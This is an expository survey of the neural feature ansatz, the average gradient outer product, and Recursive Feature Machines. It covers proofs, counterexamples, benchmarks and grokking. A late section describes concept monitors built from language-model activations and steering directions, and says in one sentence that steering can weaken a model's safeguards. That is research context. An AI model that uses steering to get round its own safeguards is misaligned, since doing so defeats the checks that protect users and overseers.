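An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer. The 2022 preprint stated this one as proportionality, $s=1$. Later work allows a power $s$, which changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, report that the 2024 *Science* paper proposes $s=1/2$ and proves it for two-layer linear networks under conditions on training and initialization.

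For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit with weights $(2,0)$, and an output weight of 2 computes $f(x)=4x_1$, whose gradient is $(4,0)$ everywhere. Its AGOP is $\mathrm{diag}(16,0)$, and $W^\top W$ is $\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$, the square root of the AGOP.

With only one nonzero entry in each matrix, though, $W^\top W$ would be proportional to any positive power of the AGOP. Adding a second hidden unit and a second output distinguishes the exponents. If both weight matrices are $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the network computes $(4x_1,x_2)$. Its AGOP is $\mathrm{diag}(16,1)$, and $W^\top W$ is $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, which is again the square root of the AGOP but is no longer proportional to it. The cosine similarity of the two matrices is still 0.98, close to the value of 1 for proportional matrices.

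Other weights can also produce the same function. If the first layer is the identity and the second is $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, then $W^\top W$ is the identity, which is not proportional to any positive power of the AGOP. The NFA is therefore a claim about both the function and how training divides it among the layers.

The chain rule shows what the claim requires. Let $K$ be the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's output $Wx$. Then

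$$\mathrm{AGOP}=W^\top K\,W.$$

Some agreement is automatic because $W$ appears on both sides of the NFA. An input direction in the null space of $W$ cannot affect the output through that layer. Any further agreement depends on $K$. If the output is equally sensitive to all hidden directions, $K$ is a multiple of the identity and the NFA holds with $s=1$. If the later layers amplify the same hidden directions as $W$ does, so that $K=WW^\top$, the AGOP is $(W^\top W)^2$ and $s=1/2$.

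### Correlations in trained networks

The preprint's main test covers 121 classification tasks on tabular data. On each task, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units and computed the correlation between the entries of the two matrices, using $s=1$. The median correlation was above 0.85. Correlations between each trained neural feature matrix and the one at initialization were consistently lower. The difference was smaller in the first layer, where the matrix has only about 29 rows on average.

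They also trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes. The first-layer correlation ranged from 0.970 for neckties to 0.998 for smiling. The correlation was lower in deeper layers. In a network that detects rosy cheeks, it was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the other four.

On the glasses task, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared a fully trained network with one whose first layer stayed at its random initial values. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network had a much lower test error. The diagonal of its first neural feature matrix also showed the outline of a pair of glasses. The comparison links the change in the matrix to better prediction.

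The correlation also held with other activation functions and with the Adam optimizer. Across five widths and five initialization schemes, it was higher in narrower networks and in those initialized near zero, where theory predicts feature learning rather than the kernel regime.

According to Tansley and colleagues, the *Science* paper extends the evidence to convolutional and recurrent networks and to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (2024) describes the two matrices as highly correlated in all layers of trained networks, including the image network VGG, vision transformers and GPT models.

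In the preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first-layer weights very close to zero, with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$ on the tabular tasks and $10^{-6}$ on most of the image tasks. On the tabular tasks they also subtracted the initial weights before computing the trained neural feature matrix. Otherwise, ordinary random initial weights $W_0$ would add a term $W_0^\top W_0$ that is unrelated to the data. This is a reasonable way to isolate what a network has learned, but the correlations then describe the learned part of the weights, not the complete weights of a conventionally initialized network.

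Even a score near 0.9 can mean little without a baseline. In one five-layer example from Tansley and colleagues, the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the appropriate power of the AGOP was already 0.915 before training, and it rose to 1.000. This measure differs slightly from the correlation in the preprint.

### Changing the images

If the AGOP identifies the parts of an image that a network relies on, altering those parts should change the network's predictions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a network trained on 40,000 CelebA images to detect lipstick. The network classified 90.79% of the test images correctly, but the diagonals of both matrices highlighted the eyes, not the lips.

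They then replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, and accuracy fell by 3.66 points. Replacing the eye region picked out by the AGOP instead lowered accuracy by 27.22 points, to about 64%. The network had apparently learned to use the eyes as a shortcut, presumably because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

Two matrices from the same network could be correlated even if neither identified what matters for the network's predictions. The lipstick test rules this out for one network, using images it had not seen, and the result contradicts the guess most people would make. The test also changes the image substantially, whereas the AGOP measures only the effect of infinitesimal changes. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two regions may differ in size. The test supports the AGOP as a guide to what a trained network uses, which is a weaker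 claim than that training works by computing the AGOP.

Results were similar on two constructed datasets. In the first, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class, and the network relied on the digit. In the second, a small star in the corner of the image indicated whether it showed a plane or a truck, and the network relied on the star alone.

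In a further experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries in the first neural feature matrix and trained new networks on them. Test accuracy on the CelebA tasks consistently improved, so the selected pixels were useful to networks other than the one used to select them.

### What the preprint proved

The preprint contains five theoretical results. Each makes strong assumptions about either the training or the layers above the one it studies.

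| Result | Network | Training of the layer | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | Any later layers, not trained | Any number of steps from zero | One training example |
| Proposition 2 | Any later layers, not trained | One step from zero | Any number of examples |
| Proposition 3 | Two-layer linear, infinite width, random output weights | Any number of steps from zero | Any number of examples |
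| Proposition 4 | As in Proposition 3, but with trained output weights | Two steps from zero | Any number of examples |
| Theorem 1 | ReLU network with random, infinitely wide later layers | Arbitrary weights | Average over Gaussian inputs |

Proposition 1 holds because, with a single training example $x$, every gradient step adds a multiple of $x$ to each row of $W$. If $W$ starts at zero, its rows remain multiples of $x$, so both $W^\top W$ and the AGOP are multiples of $xx^\top$. The same argument applies to Proposition 2, where the rows are multiples of $\sum_i y_ix_i$ after one step.

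In all four propositions the trained matrix has rank one, so the layer responds to a single direction. The propositions show that this is also the AGOP's direction, and they hold for every exponent $s$. They cannot show that a layer weights several directions correctly.

Theorem 1 allows many directions but gives little information about training. It assumes that the later layers are random and independent of $W$, and it uses the common simplification of replacing the weight matrices in the gradient formula with fresh random copies. Averaging over these layers makes the matrix $K$ a multiple of the identity, so the NFA holds with $s=1$. Because $W$ is arbitrary, the result also holds for a first layer that has learned nothing. When the layers train together, the later layers adapt to $W$ and the independence assumption fails.

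Beaglehole and colleagues, in *Feature Learning as Alignment*, study how the correlation arises during training. They trace it to a centred version of the NFA, which uses the change in the weights since initialization. They describe how the correlation grows early in training in terms of simple statistics of the inputs and labels, and they prove that the alignment occurs with high probability in specific high-dimensional settings. They also designed an optimization rule that greatly increases the correlation in any chosen layer, and found that it improved the features the network learned. This is better evidence for a causal role than correlations in finished networks, because the rule changes the training itself.

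### Depth and nonlinear counterexamples

Tansley and colleagues showed that the exponent depends on depth. For a linear network with $L$ layers, they proved that

$$W_1^\top W_1=(\mathrm{AGOP})^{1/L}$$

at every moment of training by gradient flow, provided the initial weights are balanced. Balanced means that $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^\top$ for each pair of neighbouring layers, a property that gradient flow preserves. With three layers, two substitutions give the result:

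$$\mathrm{AGOP}=W_1^\top W_2^\top W_3^\top W_3W_2W_1=W_1^\top(W_2^\top W_2)^2W_1=(W_1^\top W_1)^3.$$

The exponent depends on the network's depth. If one eigenvalue of the AGOP is 16 times another, the ratio of the corresponding eigenvalues of $W_1^\top W_1$ is 4 in a two-layer network but only about 1.7 in a five-layer one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues credit an earlier 2025 paper by Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy with finding the same dependence on depth.

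Ordinary initial weights are not balanced, but weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually balances them. With decay strength $\lambda$, the gap between the two sides of the formula shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$, a bound that weakens with depth. In experiments with stochastic gradient descent, Tansley and colleagues found the best match at $1/L$ when the weights started balanced or the weight decay was strong enough. They also found that deeper networks took longer to align.

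No such law holds for nonlinear networks in general. Consider the target $f_*(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A ReLU network with two hidden units represents it exactly, and up to rescaling the only possible hidden weights are the identity matrix. The AGOP is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

because both units are active on a quarter of the inputs. Every positive power of this matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries, but $W^\top W$ has none, however one rescales the units.

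This refutes exact proportionality, though not approximate agreement, since the cosine similarity between the identity and this AGOP is 0.89. The network is also as small as possible, and Tansley and colleagues note that adding a third unit with input weights $(1,1)$ and output weight zero restores the NFA with $s=1$ without changing the function. Weight decay would shrink that unit's input weights to zero, so this construction does not make the NFA a likely outcome of training.

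They also show that matching the target's AGOP is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. Adding a large constant to a function leaves its AGOP unchanged but ruins its predictions. A tiny but very rapid ripple in the target can dominate the target's AGOP, even though a model that ignores the ripple is almost perfectly accurate.

The paper's experiments on ordinary ReLU networks gave more support to the broader idea of feature learning. When targets depended on five directions out of 20, the first-layer weights of networks with two to five layers concentrated on about five directions, and this pattern became clearer with more data.

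### An exact formula at convergence

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the guess with an equation that follows from the definition of a critical point. Belkin is a coauthor, and the collaboration helped fund the work.

Let $h_i$ be the input to a layer for training example $i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss on that example. Training minimizes the average loss plus a weight-decay penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ for the layer, along with similar penalties for the others. At a critical point the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

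$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial(Wh_i)}\,h_i^\top=0.$$

Multiply on the left by $W^\top$. By the chain rule, $W^\top\,\partial\ell_i/\partial(Wh_i)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, $\nabla_h\ell_i$. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT):

$$W^\top W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top.$$

The formula holds at any depth for any layer that acts on its input only through multiplication by $W$, and it has no exponent to choose. It pairs each input with the change to that input that would most reduce the loss. The AGOP instead uses gradients of the output and does not involve the labels directly.

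In *FACT*, the later version of their paper, Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared the predictions for the first layer of five-layer networks with standard initialization. The MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Training examples | Weight decay | Correlation, FACT | Correlation, square root of AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
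| MNIST | 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.830 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.896 | 0.722 |

The FACT value is below 1 because the networks stopped near a critical point rather than at one. The AGOP values show that the NFA is still a fair approximation even when the initial weights are not near zero, although 0.722 is well below the values for faces.

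Boix-Adserà and colleagues also built a case in which the NFA fails almost completely. The target is $\tau x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ with a small $\tau$, and the network has one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Nearly every data point is $(1,1,0,0)$. With a small probability $p$, the four inputs instead take random values from 0, 1 and 2.

At the common point the target's gradient is $(\tau,\tau,0,0)$, so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two inputs. To fit the rare points, the network must still learn $x_3x_4$, which has a much larger coefficient than $x_1x_2$. Weight decay keeps the weights as small as the function allows, so most of their norm is on the last two inputs. With $\tau=0.02$ and $p=10^{-5}$, a trained network of ten hidden units had a cosine similarity of 0.994 between $W^\top W$ and FACT, and less than 0.068 between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP. The NFA can fail for any fixed exponent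 $s>0$, since suitable values of $\tau$, $p$ and $\lambda$ provably make the similarity arbitrarily small.

The data are extreme, since the term that dominates the weights is visible at only one point in 100,000. The example still shows a weakness of the AGOP. Because the AGOP averages over the data, features that matter a great deal but only at a few points contribute little to it.

To explain why the NFA usually works, Boix-Adserà and colleagues turned to a simpler model, a kernel $k(x^\top Mx')$ with a learned matrix $M=W^\top W$. In this model both the AGOP and the product $\mathrm{FACT}\cdot M$ are sums over pairs of training points, and the sums differ only in the factor that multiplies each pair. For $\mathrm{FACT}\cdot M$ the factor is $k'(x_i^\top Mx_j)$, a measure of how similar the two points are. For the AGOP it is

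$$\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^n k'(x_l^\top Mx_i)\,k'(x_l^\top Mx_j),$$

which measures how similar they are to the same other points. If the two factors are roughly proportional, so are the matrices. At convergence FACT equals $M$, which makes the AGOP proportional to $M^2$ and gives the NFA with $s=1/2$. In a kernel machine trained on addition modulo 61, a straight line related the two factors with an $R^2$ of 0.987. This is a plausible explanation for networks as well, but the derivation and the check both concern kernels.

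FACT applies only to networks trained with weight decay, because it divides by $\lambda$. Every critical point satisfies it, including bad ones, and it holds trivially when $W=0$, so it does not explain why training reaches one set of features and not another. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the weights stayed low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, although a symmetrized version did somewhat better during training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the NFA as a description of the whole of training, which FACT cannot provide.

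## Kernel machines that learn features

If the AGOP describes the features that networks learn, a kernel machine that reweights its inputs by the AGOP should behave more like a network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built such a machine, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It has no hidden layers, so any advantage over the same kernel without reweighting must come from the AGOP.

### The algorithm

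The original RFM uses the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-z\|_M)$, in which a matrix $M$ defines the distance between two inputs:

$$\|x-z\|_M^2=(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z).$$

At the start $M$ is the identity, which gives the ordinary kernel. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel predictor to the training data with the current $M$, by solving a linear system.
2. Compute the AGOP of that predictor over the training inputs.
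3. Replace $M$ with the AGOP and return to step 1.

Using $M$ in the kernel has the same effect as first multiplying every input by $M^{1/2}$. This stretches the inputs along directions that strongly affect the predictions and shrinks them along the rest. Later versions raise the AGOP to a power, typically 1/2 or 1/4, run for at most about ten iterations, and keep the iteration with the best validation accuracy.

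For example, let the target be $x_1x_2$ on three inputs that each equal $+1$ or $-1$. Its gradient is $(x_2,x_1,0)$, so the outer product has ones in the first two diagonal entries and $x_1x_2$ in the two entries beside them. Over the eight possible inputs $x_1x_2$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{AGOP}=\mathrm{diag}(1,1,0),\qquad \|x-z\|_M^2=(x_1-z_1)^2+(x_2-z_2)^2.$$

The distance no longer depends on the third input. Before the update, $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$ were equally far from $(1,1,1)$, although only $(1,1,-1)$ has the same label. After it, the kernel treats $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ as the same point, and four labelled examples are enough to determine all eight labels. A real RFM has only the gradient of its own fitted predictor, so irrelevant inputs usually lose their influence over several iterations.

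The features that RFMs learn resemble those of neural networks, at least in the one direction and one layer that Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared. On 12 CelebA tasks, the correlation between the top eigenvector of the RFM's matrix and that of the first neural feature matrix in a trained network was always above 0.99.

### Tabular data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran RFMs on the 121 tabular classification tasks that they had used to test the NFA:

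| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| Laplace kernel without feature learning | 83.76% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the best of 179 methods in an earlier study of the same datasets. The RFMs took 40 minutes in total and the networks took five hours on the same server.

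The RFM leads networks by six points, but the plain Laplace kernel already led by 4.4, so feature learning accounts for only 1.6. The benchmark therefore shows that reweighting by the AGOP helps a kernel, mostly on the larger datasets, but it is poor evidence about why networks succeed elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much these machines depend on the AGOP in particular. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced the AGOP in step 3 with a matrix derived from FACT, their exact formula for a layer's weights at convergence. Two versions of this machine averaged 85.22% and 84.99% over 120 of the datasets, compared with 85.10% for the AGOP version and 83.71% for the plain kernel. Both the FACT and AGOP machines also learned to predict the sign of the product of a few of the 50 input coordinates, and identified the right coordinates.

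So the AGOP is one of at least two matrices that work about equally well. The experiments support the general idea of stretching the inputs along directions that are useful to the current predictor, but they do not show that the AGOP in particular is the mechanism. The AGOP does have a practical advantage, because the FACT version can become unstable if iteration continues after convergence.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to larger tables. A single RFM learns one matrix for the whole dataset, which works poorly when different features matter for different examples. Suppose a label depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. An ordinary RFM marks all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM fits a quick RFM to a sample of the data, splits the data at the median along the top eigenvector of its AGOP,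 and repeats this within each group until every group has at most about 60,000 examples. It then trains a separate RFM on each group. In this example, the first split is on $x_0$, and the RFM for each half learns the three inputs that matter there.

Among 32 methods tested on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, xRFM had the lowest overall error on the 100 regression tasks and ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. The other methods included gradient-boosted decision trees, the usual choice for tabular data, and TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained for tables. On the 51 datasets of TabArena-Lite, xRFM offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and prediction speed for regression and was competitive on classification. These 2025 results do not cover newer methods. xRFM also tunes the shape of the kernel and can use only the diagonal of the AGOP, so its ranking does not measure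 the effect of the AGOP alone.

### Grokking without gradient descent

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after a model has fitted its training data. If it comes from feature learning, an RFM should show it too.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues produced the effect with 500 photographs of planes and 53 of trucks, in which a star in the corner again indicated the class. A network soon reached nearly 100% training accuracy, with a test accuracy of about 80%. With further training, its first layer began to amplify the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. An RFM on the same images had 100% training accuracy from the start, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over its iterations as its matrix concentrated on the star.

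In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic modulo a prime number, the task on which researchers first described grokking. With modulus 61, the model receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must predict the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 61. Each number is encoded as a list of 61 entries, with a 1 in the position of its value and 0s elsewhere, so the encoding doesn't indicate that 5 is next to 6. An RFM trained on a random half of the 3,721 possible pairs can learn the rule perfectly.

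Because the RFM solves its linear system exactly, its training loss is zero at every iteration. Its test accuracy stays near zero for about the first eight iterations, then jumps to 100%. During those first iterations the test loss hardly changes, even when measured only on the output for the correct answer.

The matrix $M$ changes steadily throughout. Its blocks become circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place. For multiplication, the same pattern appears once the numbers are reordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

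Circulant matrices suit this task because of their link to the Fourier transform, which represents a number $a$ by waves $\omega^{ka}$ with $\omega=e^{-2\pi i/61}$. Multiplying the waves for two numbers gives

$$\omega^{ka}\,\omega^{kb}=\omega^{k(a+b)},$$

which depends only on $a+b$ modulo 61. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that kernel machines with circulant features compute the answer in this way, as earlier work had proposed for networks. Networks trained on the task also learn circulant blocks.

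To test whether the circulant pattern is enough to learn the task, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices. Ordinary kernel machines then learned the task easily, and networks needed far less training. This is stronger evidence than the appearance of the pattern alone, because the experiment changes the features directly.

The RFM finds its predictor by solving equations and its features from a formula, without using gradient descent. The gradients in the AGOP are with respect to the inputs, and the algorithm does not follow them to reduce a loss. Grokking therefore does not require gradient descent, a neural network, or a falling training loss. Networks could still learn the same features through a different mechanism.

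The steady change in $M$ also does not make the jump predictable, because both measures Mallinar and colleagues used to track the change require knowing the solution. One measures how close the blocks are to circulant, and the other measures how closely $M$ matches the AGOP of the finished model.

### Finding the subspace before learning the function

An RFM computes its first AGOP from an ordinary kernel fit, which may be very inaccurate. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explained why the method can still work. They studied random input vectors whose $d$ entries are each $\pm1$, with a target that is a polynomial in a fixed number $r$ of unknown linear combinations of those entries.

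Let $p^*$ be the degree of the target, and let $p$ be the lowest degree for which the target's terms of degree at most $p$ involve every relevant direction. A kernel method needs about $d^{p^*}$ samples to predict accurately. Zhu and colleagues proved that the top $r$ eigenvectors of the AGOP can recover the central subspace from about $d^{p+\delta}$ samples, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

With that many samples, the kernel learns the part of the target up to degree $p$ and almost nothing else. The gradient of this part lies close to the central subspace and, by the definition of $p$, covers every direction in it. So the predictor can have large errors and still be sensitive to the right directions.

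One of their test cases has a single relevant direction, with $z=\langle u,x\rangle$ and target

$$z+\frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}}.$$

Here $p=1$ and $p^*=4$. For $d=100$, accurate prediction takes on the order of 100 million samples, but recovering the direction $u$ takes only somewhat more than 100. The two terms contribute about equally to the variance of the target, so a fit that has recovered $u$ may still leave half of the variance unexplained. In experiments at $d=100$, the AGOP likewise recovered the subspace while the test error was still large, and further RFM iterations then reduced the error substantially.

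Zhu and colleagues also proved that one update stretches the relevant directions relative to all others by a factor that grows with $d$. In the spiked covariates model of Ghorbani and colleagues, kernels do well when the informative directions have high variance. The RFM update creates this condition, so Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the second fit has a smaller effective dimension.

The saving depends on the target. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are relevant combinations, the product $z_1z_2z_3$ has $p=p^*=3$, and a single fit gives no saving. The same is true of the staircase $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$, because $z_3$ appears only in the cubic term. An RFM would have to find these directions over several iterations, which the theorem does not cover. The proof also requires each relevant direction to be spread over many inputs, although experiments suggest that recovery works in other cases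 too.

Results on repeated updates exist in simpler settings. For linear RFMs, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that with $n$ samples the learned features stay within about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of their infinite-data path at every iteration, even though each iteration reuses the same data. The paper also cites a 2025 proof that a related reweighting method learns sparse hierarchical functions efficiently if it receives fresh samples at each iteration.

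### Concepts inside language models

RFMs can also take as input a trained language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used RFMs to find directions in the space of these vectors that correspond to concepts such as toxicity. The work received funding from the NSF-Simons collaboration, and a later version appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

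The method takes texts labeled by whether the concept is present and trains one RFM per layer to predict the label from the activations at the final token. The top eigenvectors of each RFM's AGOP serve as the concept's directions in that layer. A monitor then projects a new text's activations onto these directions in all layers and combines the projections into one prediction.

The preprint compares such monitors with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was prompted to judge the text. The monitors below use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The linear monitors use linear or logistic regression instead of RFMs. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

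| Benchmark | Best monitor using an RFM | Best linear monitor | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucination), accuracy | 93.8% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
| FAVA (hallucination), accuracy | 68.4% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild (queries likely to cause hallucination), accuracy | 70.2% | 68.6% | 46.2% |
| ToxicChat (toxicity), F1 | 0.729 | 0.687 | 0.544 |

Monitors with an RFM beat the GPT-4o judge on all four benchmarks, although the difference on FAVA is smaller than the variation between data splits. The comparison favours the monitors because they trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, whereas GPT-4o only received a prompt. On ToxicChat, a model fine-tuned for that benchmark scored higher than the monitors, at 0.772.

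Most of the advantage comes from reading activations, since the linear monitors score nearly as well. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, a linear monitor slightly outperformed the RFM on ToxicChat, at 0.754 against 0.751. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the RFM raised the best F1 score with the same model from 0.825 to 0.850.

Adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations in each layer steers the model's output towards the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues compared five methods of steering models to translate. RFM directions gave the best results for translating programs from Python to JavaScript, while all five methods performed about equally well for translating between human languages. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the *Science* study covered 512 concepts, and that finding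 and applying a direction took under a minute on one graphics processor with fewer than 500 training samples. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards.

In this work the language model has already learned the features, and the RFM locates them. The results show that the AGOP is useful for reading a network's representations, but they are not evidence that the network formed them through the AGOP. Beaglehole and colleagues also consider it an open question why a direction that detects a concept can steer the model towards that concept.

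### Limits

The basic RFM learns one linear reweighting of its inputs, which corresponds to the first layer of a network. Unlike a deep network, it cannot build new features from earlier ones. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noted this limit, and researchers have since proposed convolutional and deep versions. The language-model monitors avoid the problem by taking their inputs from a deep network.

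RFMs can also fail when the training data are almost complete. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained RFMs to add modulo 61 on every pair except the 61 pairs of the form $(a,a)$. The training set contained over 98% of all pairs, but test accuracy was 0%. With a Gaussian kernel, removing one random pair from the training set raised test accuracy to 98%. A quadratic kernel reached 91% after 200 pairs were removed.

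The cause is symmetry. Swapping $a$ and $b$ does not change their sum, and the original training set contains the mirror image $(b, a)$ of each pair $(a, b)$. Removing one pair at random breaks the symmetry because its mirror image stays in the set. When Tomàs and colleagues removed pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many they removed.

The same problem arises when only one pair is missing. Each pair $(a,b)$ is the centre of a reflection that preserves all sums, so the other 3,720 pairs form a symmetric set, and the RFM gets the missing pair wrong. A random half of the data almost never has such a symmetry, which is why the earlier experiments succeeded.

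Errors in the training labels reduce the accuracy of RFMs much more than that of networks. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis at UC San Diego, Pasternak (2025) mislabeled 2% to 32% of the training examples in modular arithmetic. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, but the RFMs' accuracy fell quickly and was 68 points lower than the networks' at the highest noise level. RFMs also did much worse when some training pairs appeared several times and others not at all, while networks were largely unaffected.

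Pasternak traced most of this gap to the features. A Laplace kernel was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level when given first-layer features from a network trained with 16% wrong labels. The kernel could therefore predict well from noisy labels, but the AGOP had not produced the right features. This is probably because an RFM fits the wrong labels almost exactly from its first iteration, so its AGOP also reflects sensitivity to the errors.

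In the label-noise experiments, a modified RFM closed 64% of the gap on average. It transforms the labels with the inverse of the kernel matrix, averages the AGOP over several iterations, and uses much stronger regularization. Since it makes all three changes together, the result does not show which matters most.
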